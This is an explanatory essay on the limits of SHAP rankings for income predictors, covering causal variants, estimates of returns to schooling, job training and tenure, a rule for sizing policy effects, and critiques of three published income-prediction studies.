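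*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a blood test for diabetes to illustrate the problem. In its example, a patient's glucose level is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if they have diabetes, plus noise. Two patients both measure 125. One ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, which explains the reading without diabetes. The other ate nothing, so diabetes is the more likely explanation. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

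Their method, causal context Shapley, treats the predictor of interest as observed and the other predictors as set by hand. Setting the glucose reading by hand cuts its connection to breakfast and to diabetes, so breakfast correctly gets a value of zero. According to Martin and Haufe, causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative value here, while do-SHAP gives every predictor zero because neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes.

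A drawback of the method for income is that it only observes the predictor of interest, so that predictor's credit still includes whatever comes from its confounders. In the running example, education gets 0.19 and occupation 0.24 in both worlds, and the two no longer add up to 0.40. The method is meant to find predictors that carry real information about an outcome, and a ministry would still not learn from it how more education affects income. A simpler precaution for an income ranking is to leave out variables that income affects, such as house value or savings.

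### Where the diagram comes from

Every causal version of SHAP requires the analyst to state which variables affect which. Heskes and colleagues ask only for a rough order of groups of variables and, for each group, whether its members share a common cause or influence one another. For an income survey, the order might run from age, sex and family background to education, and then to occupation, industry and hours. Much of this order follows from timing, since people are born before they go to school and mostly go to school before they work. The relations within the last group are harder to establish, because people choose occupations partly for their hours, and employers in some industries demand long hours.

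Some researchers try to infer the diagram from the data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm that starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link when the two variables are unrelated once others are held fixed, and then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. Several diagrams often fit the data equally well, so the method estimates the effects under each and uses the average. In the running example, education, occupation and income are all related to one another whatever the analyst holds fixed, so the algorithm would remove no links and settle no directions. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, which rules out family advantage from the start.

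Other algorithms can find the direction of an arrow under special conditions. Martin and Haufe used one that works when relationships are linear and the random variation isn't normally distributed. In 3,000 simulated systems that met these conditions, it recovered the diagrams well enough to remove most of the bias from colliders. Nobody can assume that data on incomes, degrees and job categories meet the same conditions.

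More ambitious methods need even more information. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) criticise SHAP for attributing outcomes by correlation and argue that even causal SHAP can conflict with a careful causal analysis. In their example, a bank checks the credit scores of male applicants only and rejects everyone else, including Alice, who has a bad score. SHAP attributes her rejection about equally to her sex and her credit score, although the bank never looked at the score. Their own method attributes it to her sex, but requires a complete causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise. They acknowledge that a flexible model isn't enough, because many mechanisms can fit the same data.

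The arrows an analyst leaves out of a causal diagram are the hardest to defend. Few would dispute an arrow from education to occupation, but leaving out family advantage means assuming that people with more and less schooling would have earned the same, on average, had their schooling been equal. No version of SHAP tests that assumption. To find out how much of the link between schooling and income in a country comes from family advantage, researchers need either a good measure of that advantage or differences in schooling unrelated to it, such as those created by a lottery for university places.

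## Measuring what a policy could change

A ministry has to know how much schooling affects income, how much a programme could change schooling, how many people it would reach and what it would cost.

### Four tests and a sizing rule

A factor is actionable for a government if it passes four tests:

- A policy lever moves it. A ministry can fund school places or raise the leaving age, but it can't change anyone's age.
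- Moving it changes income, which owning an expensive watch does not.
- There is room to move it. If 98 percent of teenagers already finish secondary school, a programme to make them finish can do little, however much finishing is worth.
- The gain justifies the cost, including the pay people give up while they study or train.

The second and third tests each supply a number, and a rough estimate needs only one more:

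$$\text{gain in mean income} \approx \text{effect} \times \text{feasible change} \times \text{share of people reached}$$

Suppose one programme gives 5 percent of workers half a year more schooling, and a year of schooling raises pay by 8 percent. Another gives 4 percent of workers a training course that raises pay by 12 percent.

| Programme | Effect | Feasible change | Share reached | Gain in mean income |
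|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 8% a year | Half a year | 5% | 0.20% |
| Training | 12% a course | One course | 4% | 0.48% |

Training adds more than twice as much to income as the schooling programme, even if education ranks first in the income model and training isn't among the predictors. Education's mean absolute SHAP value depends partly on how much people's schooling already differs, which may be by several years, but the programme adds only six months of schooling for one worker in twenty.

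The rule assumes that the people reached earn the average income. If they earn less, the estimated gain shrinks in proportion to their income. Training programmes often recruit low earners, and if trainees earn a quarter of the average, the gain from training falls from 0.48 to 0.12 percent. Schooling then adds more if the people who get it earn at least 60 percent of the average. A government that cares most about low earners might still choose training.

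The timing of the effects also differs. Extra schooling for teenagers takes decades to reach 5 percent of the workforce, but its effect can last a whole career. A course can raise income within two years, though the gain may fade.

### Schooling

Economists usually start with the Mincer equation, named after Jacob Mincer:

$$\ln Y = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma_1 X + \gamma_2 X^2 + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is earnings, $S$ is years of schooling, $X$ is potential experience and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects earnings. The coefficient $\beta$ is the percentage gain in earnings from a year of schooling only if schooling is unrelated to everything in $\varepsilon$, such as ability and family advantage.

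Natural experiments avoid this problem by using changes in schooling that people did not choose. Suppose a law raises the leaving age, and the first pupils it covers average 0.25 years more schooling and 2 percent higher pay than those just before them. Dividing 2 by 0.25 gives an estimated return of 8 percent per year of schooling. This estimate is valid only if the law affected pay through schooling alone. It also describes only people who would otherwise have left earlier, so it may not apply to someone deciding on a master's degree. If the law had added only 0.05 years, a chance difference of 0.5 percent in pay would have looked like a return of 10 percent.

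Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025), in *Causal Returns to Education*, compare simple estimates with estimates of this kind, using 182 pairs from 140 studies in 55 countries. The simple estimates average 7.0 percent a year and the causal ones 9.7 percent. Their list of influential studies includes these:

| Country | Source of the difference in schooling | Simple estimate | Causal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
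| United States | Season of birth, which affects when pupils may leave | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Indonesia | A large school-building programme | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| US, UK and Canada | Changes in the leaving age | 7.8% | 14.2% |
| Germany | A longer period of compulsory schooling | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| United States | Differences between twins | 7.4% | 9.8% |

The causal estimates are usually higher than the simple ones, which is surprising because removing the influence of ability and family should lower them. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos offer several reasons, including that laws and new schools mostly affect people with little schooling, who may gain more than average from another year, and that errors in recorded schooling pull simple estimates down.

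Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, suspect that selective publication inflates estimates of the return to schooling. The 79 estimates they collected, all based on school-leaving and child labour laws, average 8.2 percent. Less precise studies reported larger returns, as one would expect if imprecise studies were published only when they found large effects. A standard correction lowers the average to between 6.0 and 6.4 percent, and extrapolating to a perfectly precise study gives about 3 percent. Since 24 percent of the estimates lay between 0 and 4 percent, chance error should also have produced more negative estimates than they found. Allowing for these missing studies, Clark and Nielsen put the true return at 0 to 3 percent.

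Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, answering an earlier version of this work, call large negative returns implausible and question whether such studies are missing. But even if schooling never lowers anyone's pay, small samples should sometimes produce negative estimates by chance, so their scarcity suggests some selection. The reduction to 0–3 percent is less secure because it assumes that the estimates would form a bell curve around one average without selection, and returns may differ between countries. Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera (2026), in *Education and Earnings in Europe*, used schooling reforms in 16 countries and again found substantial gains, especially for people with tertiary education.

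Twin studies compare identical twins with different amounts of schooling, which controls for shared genes and upbringing. But whatever made one twin stay in school longer may also affect pay, so these studies do not settle how much schooling itself affects pay. Clark and Nielsen consider the method unsound.

The disagreement greatly affects the cost test. Suppose half a year of schooling costs $7,500 per pupil and the pupil later earns $50,000 a year. If a full year of schooling raises pay by 8 percent, the half year adds $2,000 a year and covers its cost in under four years. If a full year raises pay by 1.5 percent, the half year adds $375 a year and takes 20 years to cover its cost. With the lower return, the schooling programme raises mean income by about 0.04 percent instead of 0.20 percent.

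### Double machine learning and causal forests

Where there is no natural experiment, researchers can compare people who are alike in everything the survey recorded before their schooling ended. An ordinary predictive model does this badly. As Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, explain, such models shrink the influence of individual variables to avoid overfitting, which biases the effect a researcher wants to measure. Double machine learning avoids this in three steps:

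1. Predict each person's income from background variables, leaving out schooling.
2. Predict each person's schooling from the same variables.
3. Subtract both predictions from the actual values, and measure how the leftover income varies with the leftover schooling.

With $Y$ for income, $W$ for schooling, $X$ for background, and $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ for the two predictive models, the third step is

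$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \big(W_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(W_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)^2}$$

Neither model should predict for people it was trained on, because it would overfit to their data and the gaps between its predictions and the actual values would be too small. *Estimating returns to special education* (2021) describes the usual solution. The researcher splits the sample at random into equal parts, trains both models on all but one part, and uses them to predict for the remaining part, then repeats this for each part.

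Suppose a survey now records family advantage $U$ in the world where it supplies half of education's direct link, and people with $U = 1$ average 0.5 on education. Those with $U = 1$ and $E = 1.5$ have a leftover education of 1. Their average log income is 0.23 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.445. The first model predicts 0.215 for everyone with $U = 1$, so their leftover income averages 0.23, which is the true total effect.

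If the analyst adds occupation to the background variables, the estimate drops to 0.05, the direct effect, because both models now account for people's jobs. In real data, even the direct effect may be wrong. Among people in the same occupation, those with less schooling often got there through talent or contacts that also raise their pay, so comparing them with their better-educated colleagues makes schooling look less valuable than it is. The rule for estimating a total effect is to leave out anything schooling could have changed, which differs from the advice to keep a doubtful predictor.

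Rehill and Biddle followed this rule with the Australian household survey HILDA. Of nearly 7,000 variables, they kept 34 that they judged schooling could not have affected, such as parents' occupations, country of birth and number of siblings. In data on 15,360 people, each additional year of education raised annual income by $5,753, with a standard error of $316 and a 95 percent interval of about $5,130 to $6,370.

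That interval covers only chance variation in who was surveyed. Rehill and Biddle say that important confounders are probably missing because most respondents joined the survey long after leaving school. They say a natural experiment would be much more convincing, and they present their estimate as a demonstration of the method. One of the 34 variables, the age people first left home, is also doubtful because some people leave home to study.

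A causal forest extends double machine learning to estimate how the effect differs between people. It grows many trees on the leftovers from the first two steps. Each tree looks for splits that separate people who gain a lot from schooling from people who gain little, whereas an ordinary regression tree looks for splits that separate high incomes from low ones. To estimate the effect for a particular kind of person, the method gives more weight to people who often land in the same leaves as that person. This helps with the sizing rule, which uses the effect for the people a programme would reach.

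In the Australian data, the estimated gains were larger for men, for middle-aged people and for those whose parents had high-status jobs. Date of birth accounted for 52 percent of the forest's splits, weighted by depth. This means only that the estimated return to schooling varies with age, though a reader used to income rankings could easily take it as evidence that age matters most for income. These characteristics also need not cause the differences in gains. If women gain less from schooling on average, the reason may be the occupations they enter or time spent looking after children.

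### Occupation and training

A ministry cannot assign people to occupations, even if occupation ranks first among predictors of income. The closest policy is training for particular jobs, which randomised trials have tested. WorkAdvance, a US programme for unemployed and low-paid adults, prepared people for work in fields such as information technology, health care and manufacturing. Four local organisations screened applicants, taught them job skills, helped them find work and stayed in touch afterwards. A lottery offered places to 1,293 of the 2,564 applicants who passed the screening. The rest could use any other service in their area.

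*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) compared people who were offered a place in the lottery with people who were not. Those offered a place earned $1,965 (13 percent) more a year in the second and third years, and still earned 12 percent more about six years after the lottery. These averages include people who never finished the course, so the "share reached" in the sizing rule should count everyone offered a place.

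The gain came mostly from better jobs. The programme raised the number of quarters in which people worked by only 5 percent, but more than doubled the share working in the targeted field, from 21 to 45 percent. Participants' occupations paid 19 percent more on average, according to census data.

Survey comparisons would, unexpectedly, have underestimated this effect. In the group without a place, people who worked in the targeted field earned about $5,000 a year more than the others. If the programme had raised pay only by moving people into the field, its results would imply a gain of $10,500 for each person moved. Katz and colleagues infer that it also raised pay in other ways, perhaps by placing people with better employers. An occupation variable leaves out much of what such a programme changes, so its rank can't predict the programme's effect, even roughly.

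The results also varied widely by provider. Per Scholas, which trained people in New York for computing jobs, raised earnings by 31 percent in years two and three, while St. Nick's Alliance, which prepared people for pest control and environmental clean-up, had almost no effect. *Employment and earnings effects of the WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*, a review by CLEAR, the US Labor Department's evidence service, reports that the average gain in year seven was $1,909 and that Per Scholas was the only site with a statistically significant gain.

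Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* reports ten years of results from that site. Earnings were 14 to 15 percent higher in years seven and eight. In years nine and ten the difference was 5 to 6 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The total earnings gain over ten years was about $42,000 per person, compared with a cost of about $8,000 in 2025 dollars. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for the long-term follow-up.

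Other programmes have done worse. *Impacts of 10 PACE and HPOG 1.0 Occupational Training Programs* (Juras, Gardiner and colleagues, 2022) reports on ten programmes for low-income adults after six years. All ten helped more people gain credentials, but only one, Year Up, raised earnings. Many participants trained for entry-level certificates, such as nursing assistant, that lead to low-paid work, and people in the comparison groups often took the same courses elsewhere. Credentials still look valuable in surveys. The US Census Bureau's *Workers With Nondegree Credentials Often Had Higher Median Earnings Than Those Without* (2026) compares the earnings of people with and without them. A model trained on such data would probably also attribute higher earnings to credentials, though nine of the ten programmes helped more people gain them without raising earnings.

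The 12 percent in the sizing example is therefore better than a typical result. Reaching 4 percent of workers would also be a very large expansion. In a country with 160 million workers, it means 6.4 million trainees, or about $51 billion if each place costs $8,000. WorkAdvance selected applicants for motivation and basic skills, but a programme of that size would have to accept people who might gain less.

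Some of the trainees' gains may also come from taking jobs that other people would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with job hunting displaced other job seekers where unemployment was high but not where it was low. They expect training to cause less displacement in fields that are short of workers. The sizing rule ignores displacement, so its result is an upper limit if trainees take some jobs from others.

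Even the result of a cost-benefit test can depend on who does the calculation. MDRC, which ran the trial, reports in *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* that benefits exceeded costs at all four sites for participants, government and society. Katz and colleagues cite the same analysis but say that St. Nick's did not pay off for society over five years. Both say that benefits exceeded costs at Per Scholas, where five years of extra earnings came to $28,661 and the net cost was $4,459.

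### Tenure

Tenure, the time someone has spent with their current employer, often ranks high in income models. Long-serving workers earn more, but people also tend to stay in jobs that pay well, so tenure could rank high even if staying longer never raised anyone's pay.

Economists have argued since the 1980s about how much job tenure raises wages, using the same US survey, which follows families over many years. In *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?* (1987), Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko used only the difference between a worker's tenure in a given year and their average tenure over the years observed in that job. The quality of the match between worker and employer is the same in every year of the job, so it can't be related to that difference. They estimated that ten years of tenure raises wages by about 7 percent.

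Robert Topel, in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages* (1991), estimated that ten years in the same job raise the wage of a typical male worker in the United States by more than 25 percent. He first measured how fast pay grows for people who stay in a job, which reflects both tenure and general experience. He then estimated the value of experience alone by comparing the starting pay of people with different amounts of it, and subtracted that to get the value of tenure. Topel argued that this method understates the value of tenure because experienced workers have had longer to find a good match, which raises their starting pay and makes experience look too valuable.

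Altonji and Nicolas Williams (2005) traced part of the gap to the timing of the wage data and to how each study adjusted for general wage growth. They estimated that ten years with an employer raises wages by about 11 percent. The question is still open, because Moshe Buchinsky and colleagues (2010) again found high returns when they modelled wages together with decisions to work and to change jobs.

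Suppose a policy, such as stricter dismissal rules or longer notice periods, kept a tenth of workers in their jobs for one more year. If ten years of tenure raise income by 7 percent and each year counts equally, mean income rises by 0.07 percent. If they raise it by 25 percent, mean income rises by 0.25 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the workers who stay would otherwise have moved to better jobs. Young workers get much of their early wage growth by changing employers.

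### Hours

Working more hours raises annual pay almost by definition, so hours pass the second test easily and usually rank high. But there is often little room to increase them. Many full-time workers already work as long as they want to or as the law allows, which in the European Union is generally an average of 48 hours a week. Employers often set a job's hours and don't let workers change them. Part-time workers may want more hours but have young children, poor health or a benefit that shrinks as they earn more. Extra hours also take up free time, so the rise in income overstates what people gain.

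Policies may have more effect on whether people work than on how many hours they work. *Labor Supply Response to the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Eissa and Liebman, 1996) examines a US reform that made a tax credit for low-paid parents more generous. It compares single women with children, who could claim the credit, with single women without children, who couldn't. The share of single mothers in the labour force rose by up to 2.8 percentage points relative to the other women, but mothers who already worked did not change their hours.

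If single mothers are 5 percent of adults, a rise of 2.8 points in their labour force participation brings 0.14 percent of adults into the labour force. If these women all find work and earn half the average income, mean income rises by 0.07 percent. A ranking based only on people with jobs would miss this effect.

### Sex, race and pay practices

No policy can change a person's sex or race, but governments and employers can change how people are hired, promoted and paid. To choose the right practice to change, they need to know where a pay gap arises.

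*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley's formula to divide the US gender pay gap among three mechanisms rather than among predictors. The mechanisms, which may differ between men and women, are how much education people get, which occupations they enter given their education, and what they are paid given both. The paper assumes that education affects occupation and that both affect pay.

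A coalition is a set of mechanisms switched from the men's version to the women's. For example, in one coalition people have men's education and men's occupations but women's pay within each job. The three mechanisms can be combined in eight ways, but only the all-male and all-female combinations exist. The researchers estimate average pay for the other six by predicting pay for one group with a model trained on the other and by reweighting one group to resemble the other. The combined estimate is right if, for each mechanism, at least one of the two methods is right.

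The data cover 18,137 men and 14,382 women in 2015. Women earned $7.91 an hour less than men, a gap of 24 percent. Women had slightly more education, which narrowed the gap, but differences in occupation widened it by a slightly larger amount, since women with degrees were more often in teaching, health care or administration and men in management or sales. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so most of the gap came from lower pay for women with the same education in the same occupation as men. Among managers with college degrees, women earned $13.77 an hour less than men.

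Raising women's schooling to match men's would therefore not narrow this gap. The third mechanism doesn't measure discrimination, because it includes everything missing from the data, such as differences between employers and years of work missed while raising children. A government can use it as a reason to look at pay and promotion within occupations, but not to choose a particular law.

From 2006, Denmark required larger firms to report pay by sex. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022), Morten Bennedsen and colleagues found that the pay gap narrowed, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. The sizing rule would score this law at or below zero because average income did not rise. The rule suits policies meant to raise incomes, but analysts should judge a policy meant to narrow a gap by how much the gap changes.

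*Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (Derenoncourt and Montialoux, 2021) studies a 1966 law that extended the US minimum wage to industries such as farming, restaurants and nursing homes, which employed nearly a third of Black workers. It compares pay in these industries with pay in industries where the minimum wage already applied. The extension explains more than 20 percent of the fall in the gap between Black and white earnings during the civil rights era. A SHAP ranking of 1966 incomes might have put race or industry near the top, but it could not have shown that extending the minimum wage would narrow the gap.

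### Advice to individuals

Zhou and Ramezani's list of "actionable" factors is advice to individuals. Computer scientists study related advice, called algorithmic recourse, which tells someone what to change to get a different decision from a model. For example, a lender that refuses a loan because the applicant's predicted income is too low might say which changes would have led to approval.

A change can raise a person's predicted income without raising their actual income. For example, a loan applicant may get a higher prediction by describing the same job as "finance associate" instead of "cashier." This kind of recourse helps the applicant get the loan but gives the lender no new information about whether they can repay it.

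Recourse can also suggest the wrong change, even for someone who acts honestly. Suppose the lender uses the running example's model, $0.1E + 0.3O$, and an applicant's predicted log income is 0.20 too low. If the calculation changes one predictor and holds the other fixed, the applicant must raise education by 2 standard deviations or occupation by 0.67, so a better job looks like the easier route. But more education also leads to a better job. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, in *Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (2021), argue that recourse should take such effects into account. The applicant then needs only 0.71 standard deviations more education, because each additional standard deviation raises the prediction by 0.28 once its effect on occupation is included.

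Even that advice describes only how to change the model's prediction. If family advantage accounts for half of education's direct link to income, 0.71 standard deviations more education raises predicted log income by 0.20 but actual log income by only 0.16. The applicant gets the loan with an income about 4 percent lower than the lender believes.

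## Judging three published rankings of income predictors

Two other studies also published rankings of income predictors with advice, one covering recent graduates in the UK and the other covering alumni of a Mexican university. Highest degree came first in Zhou and Ramezani's ranking, the university attended in the UK ranking, and age in the Mexican one.

### American wage earners

*The factors influencing financial success*, the journal version of Zhou and Ramezani's paper (2024), uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which has followed 8,984 Americans born between 1980 and 1984. It treats each interview from 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2021 as a separate record and keeps the 20,691 records with a valid income figure. The outcome is annual pay in three bands: under $50,000 (57.6 percent of records), $50,000 to $100,000 (31.3 percent) and above $100,000 (11.1 percent).

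They trained three kinds of model on 80 percent of the records, using eleven predictors, and tested them on the other 4,138. A random forest did best, placing 72.6 percent of the test records in the right band, compared with 68.0 percent for a neural network. Always guessing the lowest band would have been right 57.6 percent of the time. The forest correctly classified 87 percent of the records under $50,000 but only 42 percent of those above $100,000.

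In the SHAP ranking, degree, occupation and sex formed the top tier, hours, age and tenure the second, and the other five predictors the third. Zhou and Ramezani also ran a drop-one test, retraining the forest without one predictor at a time. The table gives the resulting loss in accuracy and in ROC area, which measures how well the model separates people in one band from people outside it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The full model's ROC area was 0.849.

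| Predictor | SHAP | Accuracy lost (points) | ROC area lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | First | 3.1 | 0.024 |
| Occupation | Second | 2.5 | 0.031 |
| Industry | Third tier | 2.4 | 0.018 |
| Race | Third tier | 1.6 | 0.010 |
| Parental household income | Third tier | 1.3 | 0.010 |
| Age | Second tier | 1.2 | 0.005 |
| Sex | Third | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Hours | Second tier | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Mother's schooling | Third tier | 0.7 | 0.006 |
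| Tenure | Second tier | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Father's schooling | Third tier | 0.3 | 0.005 |

In their preprint, Zhou and Ramezani say that this test matches the SHAP results "pretty well". It does for degree and occupation, although the two swap places when ranked by ROC area, but it doesn't for the predictors below them. Accuracy falls almost as much for industry, which SHAP put in the lowest tier, as for occupation. It falls more for race and parental household income, also in the lowest tier, than for sex, which drops from third to seventh.

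Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 4,138 test records, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the gap between occupation and industry is only about four records. Comparing two models on the same records is more precise, because only the records that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. The paper doesn't report how many there were. If they made up 10 percent of the test set, the standard error of each loss would be about 0.5 points. The losses for degree, occupation, industry and race would then be clearly distinguishable from zero, but those for hours, tenure and the parents' schooling would not. Industry's 1.4-point lead over sex would also be hard to attribute to chance.

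The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. SHAP divides the full model's predictions among all eleven predictors, whereas the drop-one test measures how much worse the model does with only the other ten. Occupation and hours partly indicate a person's sex, which may be why the forest does almost as well without sex as a predictor. That doesn't explain why industry's SHAP values are so small, and the paper describes the SHAP calculation too briefly to settle the question. For example, a model with three income bands produces three sets of SHAP values per person, and the paper doesn't explain how they were combined into one ranking.

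### Checking the records and the labels

Four interviews with 8,984 people would give 35,936 records, so Zhou and Ramezani removed 15,245. They don't say whose records these were, but the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Retention vs response rate* gives a good idea. It reports 27,497 completed interviews in the four rounds. About 8,400 of the removed records therefore belong to people who weren't interviewed in that round, and the other 6,800, a quarter of all completed interviews, lacked a valid wage figure.

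Most of these 6,800 probably had no wages. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Questionnaire Public Report* (2012) shows that, in an early round of the survey, people who reported no wage income skipped the question about the amount. Skipped questions have a negative code in the data, and Zhou and Ramezani treated negative codes as invalid. The National Longitudinal Surveys' 2017 questionnaire has a separate question about income from a person's own business, so the filter probably also removed people who lived entirely on such income. The ranking therefore describes only people with wages and would miss factors that keep people out of work.

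Zhou and Ramezani describe the split between training and test data as a share of the records and don't mention keeping each person's records together. If they split the records at random, a test record from a person with four records had a 99 percent chance of having at least one of that person's other records in the training set. They also report in the preprint that ten-fold cross-validation gave very similar results, but that would not reveal the overlap if the folds also divided records rather than people.

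One of Zhou and Ramezani's own experiments hints at the size of the effect. They trained four models, each on 4,000 records from a single year, and tested each on 1,000 other records from the same year. Nobody has two records in one year, so no one in a test set was also in that model's training data. Accuracy averaged 66.2 percent. A fifth model, trained on 1,000 records from each of the four years, averaged 68.5 percent on the same test sets. Zhou and Ramezani credit the improvement to information about people's paths over time. But the data contain about 5,200 records a year, so by a rough calculation nearly half of the people in each test set were also in the fifth model's training data in some other year. The model may have scored higher because it had already been trained on records from those people. Retesting it on people with no records in the training data would show whether that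 explains the improvement.

Several predictors also have names that don't quite match what they contain. The last column of this table is inferred from the paper's appendix and the survey's documentation.

| Name in the ranking | What Zhou and Ramezani used | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Weeks worked, added up over as many as ten jobs | Work experience more than time with one employer |
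| Yearly working hours | Hours in 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2021 | Work in the year after the one in which people earned the recorded pay |
| Parental household income | Gross household income in the 2003 data | The respondent's own household income, for those who had left home |
| Age | Age in months at each interview | Partly the survey year, and with it inflation and general wage growth |
| Highest degree | One value per person for all four rounds | In some early records, a degree the person earned later |

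The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Tenure* defines the variable as weeks with a single employer. Zhou and Ramezani added up these weeks across jobs, so people who had spent equally long with their current employer got different totals. The variable's rank is therefore weak evidence of whether staying in a job raises income.

The mismatch in hours might matter more. Respondents in 2017 reported their wages for 2016, but the paper's variable list gives their hours for 2017. Hours worked in 2016 should be among the strongest predictors of that year's pay. Leaving out the hours variable lowers performance by only 0.8 points, which fits the idea that the hours came from the wrong year.

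Parental household income is the model's main measure of family advantage besides the parents' schooling. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Income* explains that household income includes the parents' income only if the respondent lived with them, and in 2003 the respondents were between about 18 and 23. For those who had moved out, the figure may be low because they were students, even if their parents were not poor. The model therefore accounts for family advantage less well than the variable's label suggests.

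The sample also includes a supplement of 2,236 people that, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys, deliberately over-represents Black and Hispanic Americans. Zhou and Ramezani mention no survey weights, so the scores for race may not apply to the whole country.

The paper does well on one check, its handling of correlated predictors. Zhou and Ramezani found that highest degree and highest school grade were strongly correlated, as were the schooling of biological and residential parents. They kept only one variable from each pair, so near-duplicates didn't split the credit for education.

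Degree and occupation remain related, though. Zhou and Ramezani point out that Tree SHAP "does not rely on a feature-independence assumption", but neither version of Tree SHAP fully accounts for the links between predictors. They don't name the version they used, so readers can't tell how it divided the forest's shared credit between degree and occupation. Nor do they give rank intervals, which might have shown the two as tied.

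### Rewriting the advice

Zhou and Ramezani conclude that "actionable" variables such as degree, occupation and hours "hold particular significance for individuals aiming for higher incomes". To support this, they would need evidence that people can change these things and that doing so would raise their pay, but their study compares different people and estimates neither.

Other studies provide that evidence for degrees, but their estimates vary widely. The ranking doesn't show which of the 33 occupational groups to join, and many of the better-paid ones require a degree. Longer hours raise the annual pay of hourly workers, but salaried workers might gain nothing.

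They also draw conclusions about sex that their results don't support. Leaving sex out of the model lowered the number of correct test predictions by 43 out of 4,138. In the preprint, they took this as a sign of bias in data and machine-learning processes, and in the journal version, as a sign of bias affecting people's incomes. The drop shows only that adding sex slightly improves the forest's predictions when job, hours and education are already included. The same drop could occur whether the pay gap was large or small.

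A version that the study does support would be:

Among Americans aged roughly 30 to 41 who reported wages, a random forest relied most on highest degree, occupation and sex to sort people into three pay bands. Leaving out degree, occupation or industry reduced its accuracy most. The study did not estimate how much people's pay would change if they earned another degree, changed occupation or worked longer hours.

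Researchers who want to add a sentence for policymakers can take it from a study that tested a policy, such as the WorkAdvance trial of job training, and cite that study.

### UK graduates

In *Unveiling the Impact of Socioeconomic and Demographic Factors on Graduate Salaries*, Henshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.87 million survey records on graduates from the academic years 2017/18 to 2019/20. They sorted salaries into four groups, which they call minimum, living, median and top wage, and used 21 variables to predict the group. Of the ten kinds of model they tried, a random forest was the most accurate at first, at 72 percent, and a single decision tree reached 69 percent.

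The four groups differed in size, so the researchers then balanced the data by oversampling, which adds copies or artificial records to the small groups, and by undersampling, which removes records from the large ones. The decision tree's accuracy rose to 85 percent with oversampling and 99 percent with undersampling, while the forest stayed at 71 to 72 percent. The researchers declared the tree the best model for predicting UK graduate salaries and ranked its variables.

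The tree's 99 percent accuracy should have been a warning. Undersampling gives a model less to learn from, and a forest of similar trees gained nothing from it. The tree was most likely trained on the test records or copies of them. The reported test results cover about 397,000 records, spread almost evenly over the four groups. If that was the usual fifth of the data, the balanced dataset had nearly 2 million records, more than the survey itself, which is impossible if the researchers only removed records. Henshaw and colleagues warn that decision trees tend to memorise their training data, but they still base their ranking on this one.

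The university a graduate attended came first, with 14.5 percent of the total importance, followed by age (9.4 percent) and academic year (8.1 percent). Sex came sixteenth, with 2.0 percent. These shares add up to almost 100 percent, which SHAP scores do only if the analyst rescales them. Standard software reports the older "gain" measure as shares that add up to 100 percent, so the table may not contain SHAP scores. Either measure would favour the university variable in a tree that memorises its training data, because that variable has so many different values.

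Henshaw and colleagues present two further pieces of evidence for the ranking. The first is an analysis of variance, which tests whether average salaries differ between groups by more than chance would produce. All of the top twelve variables passed, but with so many records, even tiny differences would. The university had the lowest test statistic of the twelve, 30, compared with 47,136 for domicile, the place a graduate comes from. The results table suggests that the test treated every variable as a number. In that case, it measured whether salaries rise steadily with a university's code number. The code numbers are arbitrary, so the statistic, high or low, wouldn't show how much the university matters.

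The second is a questionnaire for 22 managers, personnel staff and other specialists. Of these, 90 percent agreed that the university affects salaries, but 95 percent said the same of the qualification a job requires, which the model ranked twelfth.

The coding of the variables also limits what the ranking can show. The subject a graduate studied is recorded only as science or non-science, so medicine, biology and computing may all fall into one category. The variable's rank of fifteenth could therefore mislead a school-leaver into concluding that the choice of subject hardly matters.

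Henshaw and colleagues advise universities to offer more mentoring and financial aid to disadvantaged students, governments to promote jobs in poorer regions, and employers to look at skills rather than university prestige. These may be good ideas, but the ranking is not evidence for them. The data record which university people attended, not its reputation, and the best-known universities also admit students with the best school results. The study does not separate what a university adds to pay from what its students would have earned anyway.

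### Alumni of a Mexican university

*Supervised machine learning predictive analytics for alumni income* (Gomez-Cravioto, Diaz-Ramos and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that the Tecnológico de Monterrey emailed to its former students in 2018. About 7 percent replied, and 12,275 records remained after cleaning. A gradient-boosted model used 20 variables, selected automatically from 65, to predict whether each person's current income was high or low. Age ranked first by SHAP value, followed by gender, years worked abroad and first income after graduation.

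They also predicted first incomes for 2,264 recent graduates. Logistic regression did better than the tree ensembles, and the most important variables were company size, a degree from the engineering school and a first job abroad. The two lists come from the same university and the same survey, but they differ because pay at the start of a career depends on different things from pay twenty years later.

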